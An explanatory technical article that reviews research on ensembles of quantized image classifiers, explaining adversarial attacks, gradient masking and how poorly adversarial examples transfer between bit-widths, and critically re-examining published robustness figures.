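# Ensembles of quantized neural networks and transferred adversarial examples: how to test whether the robustness is real

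## What are quantized ensembles, transferred adversarial examples and gradient masking?

A neural network that classifies images stores many numbers, called weights, and computes many more, called activations, each time it processes an image. Standard networks use 32 bits for each of these numbers. A quantized network uses far fewer bits, sometimes only one, for its weights, its activations or both, so each of those numbers can take only a few values. Engineers quantize networks mainly to fit them onto small devices. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) considers microcontrollers that typically have at most 2 megabytes of flash memory.

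A quantized ensemble runs several networks, called its members, on the same image and combines their outputs into one decision. At least some of the members are quantized. Researchers proposed such ensembles around 2019 and 2020 as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

Part of the appeal of quantized ensembles was that they needed little extra storage. *EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) counts one unit of storage for each 32-bit member and k/32 of a unit for each k-bit member. A 32-bit network with a 2-bit and a 4-bit companion therefore takes about 1.19 times (1 + 2/32 + 4/32) the storage of the 32-bit network alone, while an ensemble of ten full-precision networks takes ten times as much. Researchers also hoped that a change that fooled one member would leave the rest correct, because an altered image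 that fools one network often fails on a copy with a different bit-width. Sen and colleagues had also seen low-precision networks score better than full-precision ones under attack but worse on ordinary images, and they wanted to combine the strengths of both.

Rounding numbers and combining networks can also stop an attack from finding adversarial examples that exist. The defence then scores well in the experiment but doesn't protect against a more careful attacker.

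### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example for an image x with correct label y is a second image x′ that is close to x but that the classifier puts in a wrong class. Most work on quantized networks measures closeness by the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbation limit ε is the largest L∞ distance the attacker may use. With ε = 0.031, the attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.031, or about 8 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) writes this limit as 8/256 and other papers write 8/255, but the difference is negligible. Some attacks use the L2 distance instead, which is the straight-line distance between the two images. It can stay small while a few pixels change a lot, so a result under one measure does not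 carry over to the other.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used only a linear model to explain why such small changes can matter. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, raises the sum by ε·m·n. The limit ε stays the same for larger images, but this increase grows with n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so at ε = 0.031 the sum rises by about 95m.

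Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after an attack. The true value counts an image as safe only if no allowed change could fool the classifier. An experimenter can check only the changes that the attack produced, and so counts an image as safe even when the attack missed an adversarial example that exists. The measured value is therefore always at least as high as the true one.

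*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes two ways to evaluate a network's robustness. One is to prove a lower bound, which is sound but hard. The other is to attack the network and obtain an upper bound, which is easy but of little use if the attack is weak. Athalye and colleagues point out that, as a result, one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

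### How the standard attacks search

An attack usually tries to raise the loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the network's output for the image x moves away from the correct label y. It does this by changing the image while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training lowers the loss by changing the weights. To decide how to change the image, the attack uses the gradient ∇L, here always taken with respect to the image. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

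The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The attack moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This would be the best move if the loss were linear in the image. Real networks are only roughly linear, so one long step can overshoot where the loss curves.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. It starts from a random point within the limit and repeats

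xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Clip pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The basic iterative method (BIM) follows the same rule but starts from the unaltered image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, presented PGD as the inner half of a two-sided problem, in which the attacker looks for the allowed change δ with the highest loss and the designer looks for weights θ that keep even this worst loss low:

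minimize over θ the average, over images, of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training means training a network on the examples that the inner search finds. To test this search, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though isolated points with higher loss could still exist. Their evidence comes from networks without internal rounding steps, which matters below. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

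The choice of attack can determine whether a network appears robust. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested a network trained on FGSM examples with a limit of 16/255. It classified 71% of unaltered images correctly. FGSM at 8/255 raised its accuracy to 77%, while PGD at the same limit reduced it to 0%.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem around and looks for the smallest change that works. In its L2 form it minimizes

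‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second is a penalty that stays positive until the classifier outputs the class t that the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between the two; the attack finds a good c by repeated trial. The penalty uses logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before its final softmax step turns them into probabilities:

f(x′) = max( highest logit among the other classes − logit of class t, −κ )

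The confidence parameter κ ("kappa") controls how far the attack pushes an image past the boundary between classes. The penalty stops falling once the score for class t exceeds the highest score among the other classes by κ, so a tie is enough when κ = 0, while κ = 20 requires a gap of 20. A larger κ requires a larger change to the image, but makes the first network misclassify it by a wider margin.

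That margin helps an adversarial example fool a second network. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested examples made on one against the other. The success rate climbed steadily between κ = 0 and κ = 20, then levelled off near 100%. Against a network with a defence called defensive distillation, reaching that rate took κ = 40. Testing transfer only at κ = 0 therefore greatly underestimates how often an attacker could succeed.

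### What rounding does to a small change

Many of the experiments on quantized ensembles use the quantizer from Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and a bit-width n:

Q(x, n) = round((2ⁿ − 1) · x) / (2ⁿ − 1)

With two bits, 2ⁿ − 1 is 3, and the possible outputs are 0, 0.333, 0.667 and 1. If x is 0.40, then 3x is 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the output is 0.333. Raising x by 0.031 to 0.431 increases 3x to 1.293, which also rounds to 1, so the output stays the same. If x is 0.49 instead, 3x is 1.47, which rounds to 1 and again gives 0.333. But raising x by the same 0.031 to 0.521 increases 3x to 1.563, which rounds to 2 and gives 0.667. The output has changed by 0.333, about eleven times as much as x.

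Which of the two happens depends on how close the value is to a rounding border, and the number of borders depends on the bit-width. The approximate figures below are for a change of 0.031 in values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Bits | Possible values | Gap between them | Share of values that cross a border | Growth of the change when they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3% | 32-fold |
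| 2 | 4 | 0.333 | 9% | 11-fold |
| 3 | 8 | 0.143 | 22% | 4.6-fold |
| 4 | 16 | 0.067 | 47% | 2.2-fold |

In every row the share times the growth is about 1, so rounding leaves the average size of small changes about the same. It erases most of them and enlarges the rest, at places that differ between bit-widths.

A network can round its input, its weights or its activations, and the choice matters to an attacker. Image files already round the input to some extent, since an 8-bit file cannot record a change much smaller than 1/255, and a defence may round more coarsely before the network sees the image. Rounding the weights happens once, when the network is built. Zhou and colleagues squeeze the weights into the range from 0 to 1, apply Q and stretch the result to run from −1 to 1, so a 2-bit weight is −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. The weights are then constants, and the output still varies smoothly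 with the image. Rounding the activations disrupts this smoothness because it happens for every image, between the pixels and the loss. Bernhard and colleagues therefore test "weight quantization" and "full quantization" (weights and activations) separately.

A "2-bit network" may also have layers that are not quantized to 2 bits. Zhou and colleagues left the weights of the first layer and the whole last layer unquantized in most of their experiments, and Bernhard and colleagues made a similar exception for the input layer and the last dense layer.

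Rounding activations blocks the gradients that training and many attacks rely on. A function that can output only a few values is flat almost everywhere, with jumps between the flat parts, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. By the chain rule, this zero slope makes the gradient zero for everything before the rounding step. Training stalls, and so does a naive PGD attack, because it moves the image by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero.

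The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. The network rounds as normal on the forward pass, but on the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the software treats the rounding step as if it had slope 1, so the gradient passes through unchanged. At x = 0.40, for example, the estimator uses 1 although the true slope is 0. A slope of 1 is wrong at any given point, but the table suggests it is a reasonable guess, because the average slope of the staircase is 1. Networks with 1-bit weights or activations often use a variant that passes the gradient only where the incoming value lies between −1 and 1.

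Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, where they used it for neurons that switch on or off at random. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that some authors now use the name for the crude constant slope and others for a more principled estimator for random neurons. In work on attacking quantized networks, the name nearly always refers to the constant slope.

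An attacker can use the same trick, which Athalye and colleagues generalized as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network forward, but on the backward pass it replaces the layer that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth approximation. When they used the approximation in both directions, the attack lost most of its strength against one defence and all of it against another. BPDA also tends to need more iterations than an ordinary attack, because each step is slightly inaccurate.

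### How members combine, and who attacks them

The simplest way to combine members is to average their probabilities and output the class with the highest average. A majority vote counts only each member's top class. The third rule, agreement with rejection, outputs a class only when at least m members choose it, and otherwise rejects the image.

Averaging, majority voting and requiring at least m members to agree can give different results for the same image. Suppose three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.40, and give "dog" the rest. The average for "cat" is 0.60, so averaging outputs "cat". Majority voting outputs "dog", by two votes to one. If m is 3, the ensemble outputs nothing because the members don't all agree.

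Sen and colleagues tried the first two rules and found that averaging gave better accuracy under attack with two members, while voting did better with more than two. Bernhard and colleagues used the third rule, rejection, with one full-precision network and four quantized ones. Rejection complicates the scoring because an attacked image can be classified correctly, classified incorrectly or rejected. Bernhard and colleagues count a rejected adversarial example as a success for the defence. This is reasonable, but the resulting figure is not a robust accuracy and should not be compared with one, because a system that rejected every image would score perfectly.

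An attacker's options depend on what they know about the target. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture, weights and combination rule. If the defence makes random choices, this attacker knows their probabilities but not their outcomes.

A query attacker cannot see inside and can only submit images and read the outputs. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, mention both score-based attacks, which use the target's class scores, and decision-based attacks, which make do with the final label. Two score-based methods recur in the work on quantized networks. ZOO (zeroth-order optimization) estimates the slope for one pixel at a time by nudging it a small distance h each way:

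slope for pixel i ≈ ( g(x + h·eᵢ) − g(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here g is the quantity the attack is meant to change, and eᵢ selects pixel i. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) changes all the pixels slightly at once in random directions and compares the outputs. This gives a noisier estimate but needs far fewer queries.

A transfer attacker makes adversarial examples on a different network, the surrogate, and applies them to the target in the hope that they still work. The surrogate may be a public model or a copy of the target that the attacker has trained. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to build such a copy by querying the target for labels on well-chosen inputs. Bernhard and colleagues' main scenario is especially natural for quantized networks. A phone runs a compressed version of a well-known network, and the attacker has the full-precision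 original and uses it as the surrogate.

The white-box attacker is the strongest of the three, because it can also send queries and build surrogates as the other two do. A network may hold up well against transferred examples and still fail on every image when someone attacks it directly, so a transfer result alone shows robustness only against a weak attacker.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist nearby. Gomes illustrates it with a point, a class border and an arrow for the gradient. An attack that follows the arrow fails on a robust network because the border has moved away from the point. It also fails on a masked network, but only because the arrow has turned away from the border, which has not moved.

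Athalye and colleagues sort the causes into three groups.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the model contains a step with no useful derivative or because the arithmetic is numerically unstable. Rounded activations belong here.
- Random gradients (they write "stochastic") come from defences that make random choices at test time, such as picking a different network for each image. A gradient from one draw may say little about the next.
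- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or blow up, usually because the computation passes through very many steps.

Gradients can vanish in a shallow network too. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Carlini and Wagner found that it raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. With logits that large, the softmax outputs are so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack works on the logits, before the softmax, and it found an adversarial example for every image, at about the same distance as without distillation.

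Attackers have a known countermeasure for each cause of masked gradients. They handle shattered gradients with BPDA, whose simplest form is the straight-through estimator. They handle random gradients by averaging over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. When gradients vanish or explode, they rewrite the problem in variables whose gradients do neither. Athalye and colleagues used these tools to re-examine nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

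Two years later, most papers proposing defences tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. This did not help much. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, including the mixed-precision ensemble EMPIR. Masking does leave warning signs, such as a one-step attack succeeding more often than an iterative one, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual list of these signs is not a conclusive test.

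An attacker can also get around masking without using the target's gradients, by making the examples on a surrogate whose gradients work. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that a network with a defence tuned to small changes (ε = 0.15) misclassified up to 71.25% of the examples made on a surrogate. This method is less reliable against quantized networks, because examples made at one precision often fail at another. The gradient attack can therefore fail because of masking, and the transfer attack because of the change in precision, even when the network has adversarial examples within the limit around nearly every test image.

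## Why do adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks of different precision?

The claim that adversarial examples transfer poorly between precisions comes mainly from Bernhard and colleagues, who based their rejecting ensemble on it. They used CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), two sets of small colour images with ten classes each. On each set they trained nine networks with the same layers. One had full precision, four had weights and activations rounded to 1, 2, 3 or 4 bits, and four had only the weights rounded. They attacked each network and tested the altered images on the other eight.

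FGSM, BIM and SPSA had a perturbation limit of ε = 0.03. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit, so its reported results use the confidence value κ that transferred best among several tried between 5 and 25. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, after BIM. Each column is a target network, and every network below 32 bits has both weights and activations rounded.

| Examples made on | 32-bit | 1-bit | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit |
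|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| 32-bit | 7 | 64 | 32 | 38 | 26 |
| 1-bit | 88 | 66 | 86 | 79 | 86 |
| 2-bit | 30 | 68 | 6 | 39 | 20 |
| 3-bit | 38 | 67 | 35 | 11 | 33 |
| 4-bit | 32 | 69 | 26 | 42 | 6 |

Attacking a 2-, 3- or 4-bit network directly leaves it 6% to 11% accurate, while examples made on the full-precision network leave it 26% to 38% accurate. The transferred examples are weaker, but "poor transfer" is a strong term for the difference. They still cut the 4-bit network's accuracy from 88% to 26%, fooling it on about 70% of the images it had been getting right. They were less effective on SVHN, where the accuracy of the 2- to 4-bit networks fell from 95% to between 53% and 55%.

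Almost no adversarial examples transfer to the 1-bit network, however, and examples made on it barely affect the others. The BIM row exaggerates this, because BIM mostly failed on the 1-bit network itself (66% accuracy, down from 79%) and so produced few adversarial examples to transfer. SPSA gives better evidence, because it cut the 1-bit network's accuracy to 16% and the resulting examples still left the other four at 76% to 81%.

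1-bit activations seem to block transfer, while 1-bit weights make little difference. On BIM examples from the full-precision network, the networks with only their weights rounded had 27% to 33% accuracy, with no trend from 4 bits down to 1. A network with 1-bit weights and ordinary activations had 28% accuracy, compared with 64% for one with 1-bit weights and 1-bit activations.

### How much of the loss comes from precision?

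Bernhard and colleagues trained each network separately and had no second full-precision network for comparison. Two full-precision networks that start from different random weights also share only some of their adversarial examples, so the difference in precision may not explain all of the poor transfer.

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, measured how many they share. Their metric takes only the test images that both networks classify correctly before the attack:

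transferability = (examples that fool both source and target) / (examples that fool the source)

This is a cleaner measure than the accuracy in the table above, which also depends on the target's ordinary mistakes and on how often the attack worked on the source.

The researchers trained ten full-precision copies of each design with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard training algorithm, changing only the random seed. They then ran PGD for 40 steps at ε = 8/255. On CIFAR-10, 90% of the examples transferred between copies of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design. Between copies of VGG-11, an older and simpler design, 59% transferred, or 83% when the network used batch normalization, a step that rescales activations.

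BIM examples from Bernhard and colleagues' full-precision network fooled their 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks on about 57% to 70% of the images those networks had classified correctly, based on a rough conversion of the reported accuracies to the same measure. This overlaps with the range for pairs of full-precision networks, so much of the loss in transfer at 2 to 4 bits could come simply from training a second network. The rate for the 1-bit network was about 19%, well below that range.

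Ravikumar and colleagues then varied the precision of the input, the weights and the activations separately. Rounding the input to 1 or 2 bits per colour value greatly reduced transfer under both PGD and Carlini-Wagner. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 93% to 88% with 2-bit inputs and to 78% with 1-bit inputs. They found that the effect of weight and activation precision varied with the dataset and the architecture, and they gave no general recommendation.

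One likely reason for the difference is that ε limits how much each pixel can change, so few pixels can cross the rounding threshold of a 1-bit input. Changes deeper in the network have no such limit, and the perturbation may have grown considerably before it reaches a rounding step.

Transfer was also asymmetric. Examples made on the network with 2-bit inputs fooled other networks far more often than examples from those networks fooled it. In Bernhard and colleagues' results, SPSA examples made at full precision similarly left the fully quantized 2-bit network at 28% accuracy, while examples made on the 2-bit network left the full-precision one at 57%. A test in one direction is therefore weak evidence about transfer in the other.

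### Does rounding erase the change?

Bernhard and colleagues offer two explanations for poor transfer. One is that rounding erases the adversarial change, which they call "quantization value shift". They illustrate it with a toy example in which rounding the weights cancels the attack, but they did not measure how often this happens in a trained network.

Their own results make erasure doubtful as a general cause. If rounding the activations erased the adversarial change, networks with ordinary activations should be much easier to fool, but at 2 to 4 bits they were not. BIM examples made on full-precision networks left them with 27% to 33% accuracy, compared with 26% to 38% for networks with rounded activations. Erasure remains plausible for 1-bit activations, where the gap is large.

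*David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) provides more direct evidence from networks for microcontrollers. Costa and Pinto rounded trained full-precision networks to 16 and 8 bits, so separate training cannot explain their results. The table gives each network's accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10 adversarial examples that they made on the 32-bit network and rounded for the other two. The second column is the average L2 size of the change to the image divided by √3072, a rough measure of how far a typical colour value moved.

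| Attack | Typical change | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.0014 | 7 | 46 | 78 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 0.0014 | 0 | 34 | 76 |
| Boundary | 0.0034 | 8 | 63 | 70 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0031 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L∞) | 0.0047 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With 8 bits covering the range from 0 to 1, the input levels are about 0.004 apart. The original pixel values are already at these levels, so a change of less than about 0.002 is rounded away. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest border between classes, and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner both typically make changes smaller than that. This fits the steep rise in accuracy from 16 to 8 bits.

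But 16-bit rounding is 256 times finer than 8-bit rounding and should erase almost nothing, yet accuracy under DeepFool still rose from 7% to 46%. The effect is clearer with the Boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it as close to the original as it can while keeping it misclassified. Its typical change is slightly larger than that of AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, yet the 16-bit network's accuracy was 63% on its examples and 8% on AutoAttack's. When an attack stops right at the border between classes, a tiny shift of the border can put the image back in the correct class.

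Rounding can therefore erase very small changes to the input, but this can't explain much of the poor transfer at ε = 0.03 unless the rounding is far coarser than 8 bits. Costa and Pinto saw the same effect with PGD. Accuracy at 8 bits fell in steps, each after the change passed some threshold, while the 16-bit and 32-bit curves for CIFAR-10 coincided.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization Aware Attack*, looked for erasure inside the network. For layer k, with activations fₖ, they computed

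divergence = ‖fₖ(x′) − fₖ(x)‖ / ‖fₖ(x)‖

which is how far the attack moves the activations, relative to their size. Examples made on a full-precision ResNet-34 moved the activations of its 2- to 5-bit versions much less than a direct attack did. They read this as a sign of erasure. A badly aimed change would also move the activations only a little, whether or not any rounding took place, so the measurement does not separate the two explanations.

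### Do the gradients point in different directions?

Bernhard and colleagues' other explanation is that the attack is badly aimed. A transfer attacker follows the surrogate's gradient, and if the target's gradient points elsewhere, the attacker moves the image in a direction that hardly raises the target's loss. To check this, they measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

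The result is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. On CIFAR-10, the values between networks of different precision were fairly close to 0, and closest for pairs that included the fully 1-bit network. Adversarial examples also transferred worst between the networks in those pairs, which is the best support for this explanation. The comparison again lacks a pair of full-precision networks, so it can't show that the difference in precision caused the gradients to point in different directions. Also, for networks with rounded activations, the gradients are only straight-through estimates.

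Adversarial examples can also transfer when the cosine between the two networks' gradients is close to 0. In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.1 means that the gradients are related. If the entries of both gradients roughly follow a bell curve and the cosine is ρ, then to a first approximation an FGSM step computed on the surrogate raises the target's loss by ρ times as much as a step computed on the target itself. With ρ = 0.12 and ε = 0.03, the transferred attack has about the same effect as a direct attack with ε = 0.0036. That can be enough, since Costa and Pinto's AutoAttack examples, whose largest change was below 0.005, reduced an undefended full-precision network to 7% accuracy.

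Yang and colleagues attacked 16 targets of various designs and precisions on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The gradients of a full-precision ResNet-34 had an average cosine of 0.118 with those of the targets. Attacks made with a ResNet-34 surrogate and MIM, a version of BIM with momentum, still fooled the seven full-precision targets on 58% of images on average, and the nine quantized ones on 82%. The perturbation limit was ε = 16/255, about twice the limit Bernhard and colleagues used.

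Costa and Pinto's measurements weaken the explanation further. They converted their 8- and 16-bit CIFAR-10 networks back to full precision to obtain gradients, and found that these had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the original network's gradients. They attribute poor transfer to this misalignment, but AutoAttack and the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner transferred almost completely between the same networks. A cosine of zero is also odd for the 16-bit network, since 16-bit rounding should barely change the function. They report that about 70% of the entries in the original network's estimated gradients were zero, so vanishing gradients may have distorted the comparison.

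Misaligned gradients probably contribute to the poor transfer, especially for networks with 1-bit activations. But the cosine similarity between two networks' gradients at the unaltered image poorly predicts how many examples will transfer, because an iterative attack recomputes its direction at every step.

### How much depends on the attack

Transfer rates can vary widely with the choice of attack, even between networks of the same precision. Ravikumar and colleagues tested full-precision ResNet-18s that were trained with SGD on CIFAR-10 and differed only in their random seeds. PGD examples transferred 90% of the time, and DeepFool examples 5.5%. Carlini-Wagner examples transferred 3.9% of the time at κ = 0 and 83% at κ = 30. Low transfer at κ = 0 is therefore not evidence that two networks differ in precision.

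Raising κ from 0 to 30 also increased the average L2 size from 0.18 to 0.99 and the average largest change to one value from 0.019 to 0.086. The PGD examples had an L2 size of 1.41 but never changed a value by more than 0.031. Which attack is smaller at κ = 30 therefore depends on how size is measured, so a fair comparison has to fix both the measure and the limit.

κ also isn't comparable across networks, because it is measured in logits, and some networks have larger logits than others. For ResNet-18s trained with Adam, another common training algorithm, κ = 30 produced perturbations with an average L2 size of only 0.27, and 25% of the examples transferred. PGD examples transferred 98% of the time between the same networks. Differences in logit size may also explain part of the asymmetry in transfer between networks. With Carlini-Wagner at κ = 30, 88% of examples transferred from SGD-trained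 to Adam-trained ResNets, but only 15% transferred in the other direction. With PGD, the figures were 92% and 95%.

The same problem appears in Bernhard and colleagues' appendix. They ran ZOO, a relative of Carlini-Wagner, at κ = 0. On CIFAR-10 it fooled the full-precision network on every image, but the fully quantized networks kept 76% to 84% accuracy on the same examples. Carlini-Wagner examples with a tuned κ reduced their accuracy to between 32% and 64%. Bernhard and colleagues were right to tune κ, and their conclusions rest mainly on the stronger attacks. The tuning mattered even more on SVHN, where Carlini-Wagner left the 2- to 4-bit networks with 23% to 27% accuracy, half of what BIM left, though it changed single values by up to 0.11 on average.

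The perturbation limit, ε, can also change how pairs of networks rank by transfer. Ravikumar and colleagues counted transferred images at 20 values of ε and found that the curves for different pairs cross, so the pair with the least transfer at one limit may not have the least at another. The main text of *TREND* nonetheless treats one value of ε as representative in most cases.

### Later tests across bit-widths

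Yang and colleagues tested the claim that adversarial examples transfer poorly between precisions. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet at six precisions, from 32 bits down to 2, and attacked with MIM at ε = 16/255. The table gives the percentage of images on which examples from a full-precision surrogate fooled each target.

| Surrogate → target | 32-bit | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
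|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 88 | 88 | 85 |
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-34 | 100 | 99 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 77 |
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-34 | 83 | 82 | 77 | 78 | 77 | 78 |
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 86 | 84 | 81 |

Lower precision reduced transfer within one architecture, but even at 2 bits at least 77% of the attacks succeeded. Changing the architecture while keeping full precision lowered the success rate by 10 to 17 points, not much less than the 15 to 23 points from dropping to 2 bits. For ResNet-34, nearly all of the drop came between 8 and 5 bits. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that rounding erases the perturbation, because that effect should grow with every bit removed. A difference in how the networks were trained might explain it better, though Yang and colleagues did not test that.

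They also found that when the target had a different architecture, adversarial examples from a 2-bit surrogate transferred better on average than those from a full-precision one, so precision matters when choosing a surrogate and also affects the target's resistance.

Other recent work uses patches, which change only a small region of the image but can change it by any amount. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that a patch made on ResNet-20 succeeded 84% of the time on a full-precision ResNet-56 and 79% on a full-precision VGG-19. A patch made on ResNet-56 succeeded 71% of the time on a 2-bit VGG-19. Large changes should survive rounding, so the erasure account predicts these results, but they don't show how well attacks limited to a small ε transfer. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), a defence that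 trains quantized networks against patches kept attack success low at every precision from 32 bits to 2. The full-precision network benefited too, so the benefit came from the training.

### Are quantized targets easier to fool?

In a recent survey, *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite claim to Bernhard and colleagues. They write that transfer attacks are often more successful against quantized targets than against unquantized ones, because the surrogate's smooth gradients approximate the quantized model's general direction. They give no source for this comparison. The preceding sentence, on transfer attacks in general, cites Yang and colleagues, whose results only partly support the claim.

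The table above contradicts it, because the 2-bit target was harder to fool than the full-precision one in all four rows. But in another of Yang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, 2-bit targets were easier to fool. With a ResNet-34 surrogate, MIM succeeded on 76% of images against a full-precision ResNet-50 and on 88% against a 2-bit version. For VGG-16 the figures were 76% and 87%.

These higher figures may partly reflect mistakes the target networks would make without an attack. Yang and colleagues count any wrong answer on the altered image as a success, and they do not say that they excluded images the target already got wrong. A network that misclassifies 30% of unaltered images would show a success rate of about 30% with no attack at all. Very coarse rounding tends to lower accuracy, so this way of counting would inflate success rates most for low-bit targets. Ravikumar and colleagues'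 metric avoids the problem by excluding images the target already misclassifies.

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often against some targets at lower precision and less often against others. PGD examples from a ResNet-20 fooled a full-precision DenseNet-121 on 41% of images and a 4-bit one on 47%. The same attack fooled MobileNet-v2 on 90% of images at full precision and 38% at 4 bits. Huang and colleagues' claim that transfer is "often" poor therefore rests on some ImageNet targets, and on a measure that may count images the target already misclassified as successful attacks.

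## Does requiring agreement between quantized networks stop transferred examples?

Bernhard and colleagues expected networks of different precision to disagree about a transferred example, so they built an ensemble that rejects an input unless at least m of its five members predict the same class. One member runs at full precision, and the other four have weights and activations rounded to 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits.

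They first measured how often the members agree. On CIFAR-10, 31% of the FGSM examples that fooled the full-precision network also fooled the other four members, while 88% of those that failed to fool it also failed to fool the other four. Disagreement therefore gives some indication of whether an attack has worked.

They then scored the filter with two measures:

prediction rate = images answered / all images

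defence accuracy = 1 − (attacked images answered wrongly / all attacked images)

Requiring more networks to agree (a larger m) prevents more wrong answers but makes the ensemble reject more ordinary images. Bernhard and colleagues chose m = 4 for CIFAR-10 and m = 5 (unanimity) for SVHN. On both datasets the ensemble answered 87% of the unaltered test images, and 90% of its answers on CIFAR-10 and 98% on SVHN were correct. The agreement rates they report imply that, if unanimity had been required on CIFAR-10, the ensemble would have answered only about 71% of unaltered images, with about 94% accuracy.

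Of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble classified 78% correctly and 9% incorrectly, and rejected the other 13%. The full-precision network alone classified 89% correctly and 11% incorrectly. The filter therefore reduced wrong answers by 2 percentage points but also reduced correct answers by 11 percentage points.

Answering only when all classifiers agree has a basis in theory. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes El-Yaniv and Wiener's result that the best strategy is to answer only when every classifier consistent with the training data agrees. This works because one of those classifiers is assumed to be correct. There is no such guarantee for five trained networks that each misclassify 11% to 21% of CIFAR-10, and they can make the same mistakes.

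### What the ensemble did with transferred examples

Defence accuracy counts every rejected attack as a success, so it can be high because the ensemble answered correctly or because it rejected most examples. The prediction rate, which is the share of examples the ensemble answers, distinguishes these cases. For Carlini-Wagner examples made on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the prediction rate is 0.54 and the defence accuracy is 0.60. The ensemble therefore answered 40% of the examples wrongly (1 − 0.60), answered 14% correctly (0.54 − 0.40) and rejected the other 46%. When it answered, it was wrong about 74% of the time (0.40 / 0.54).

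The table repeats this calculation for every attack from the full-precision network. Values are percentages of all attacked images, except in the last column.

| Attack | Prediction rate | Defence accuracy | Rejected | Right | Wrong | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 58 | 63 | 42 | 21 | 37 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 65 | 44 | 35 | 9 | 56 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 54 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 40 | 74 |
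| CIFAR-10, SPSA | 68 | 41 | 32 | 9 | 59 | 87 |
| SVHN, FGSM | 39 | 65 | 61 | 4 | 35 | 90 |
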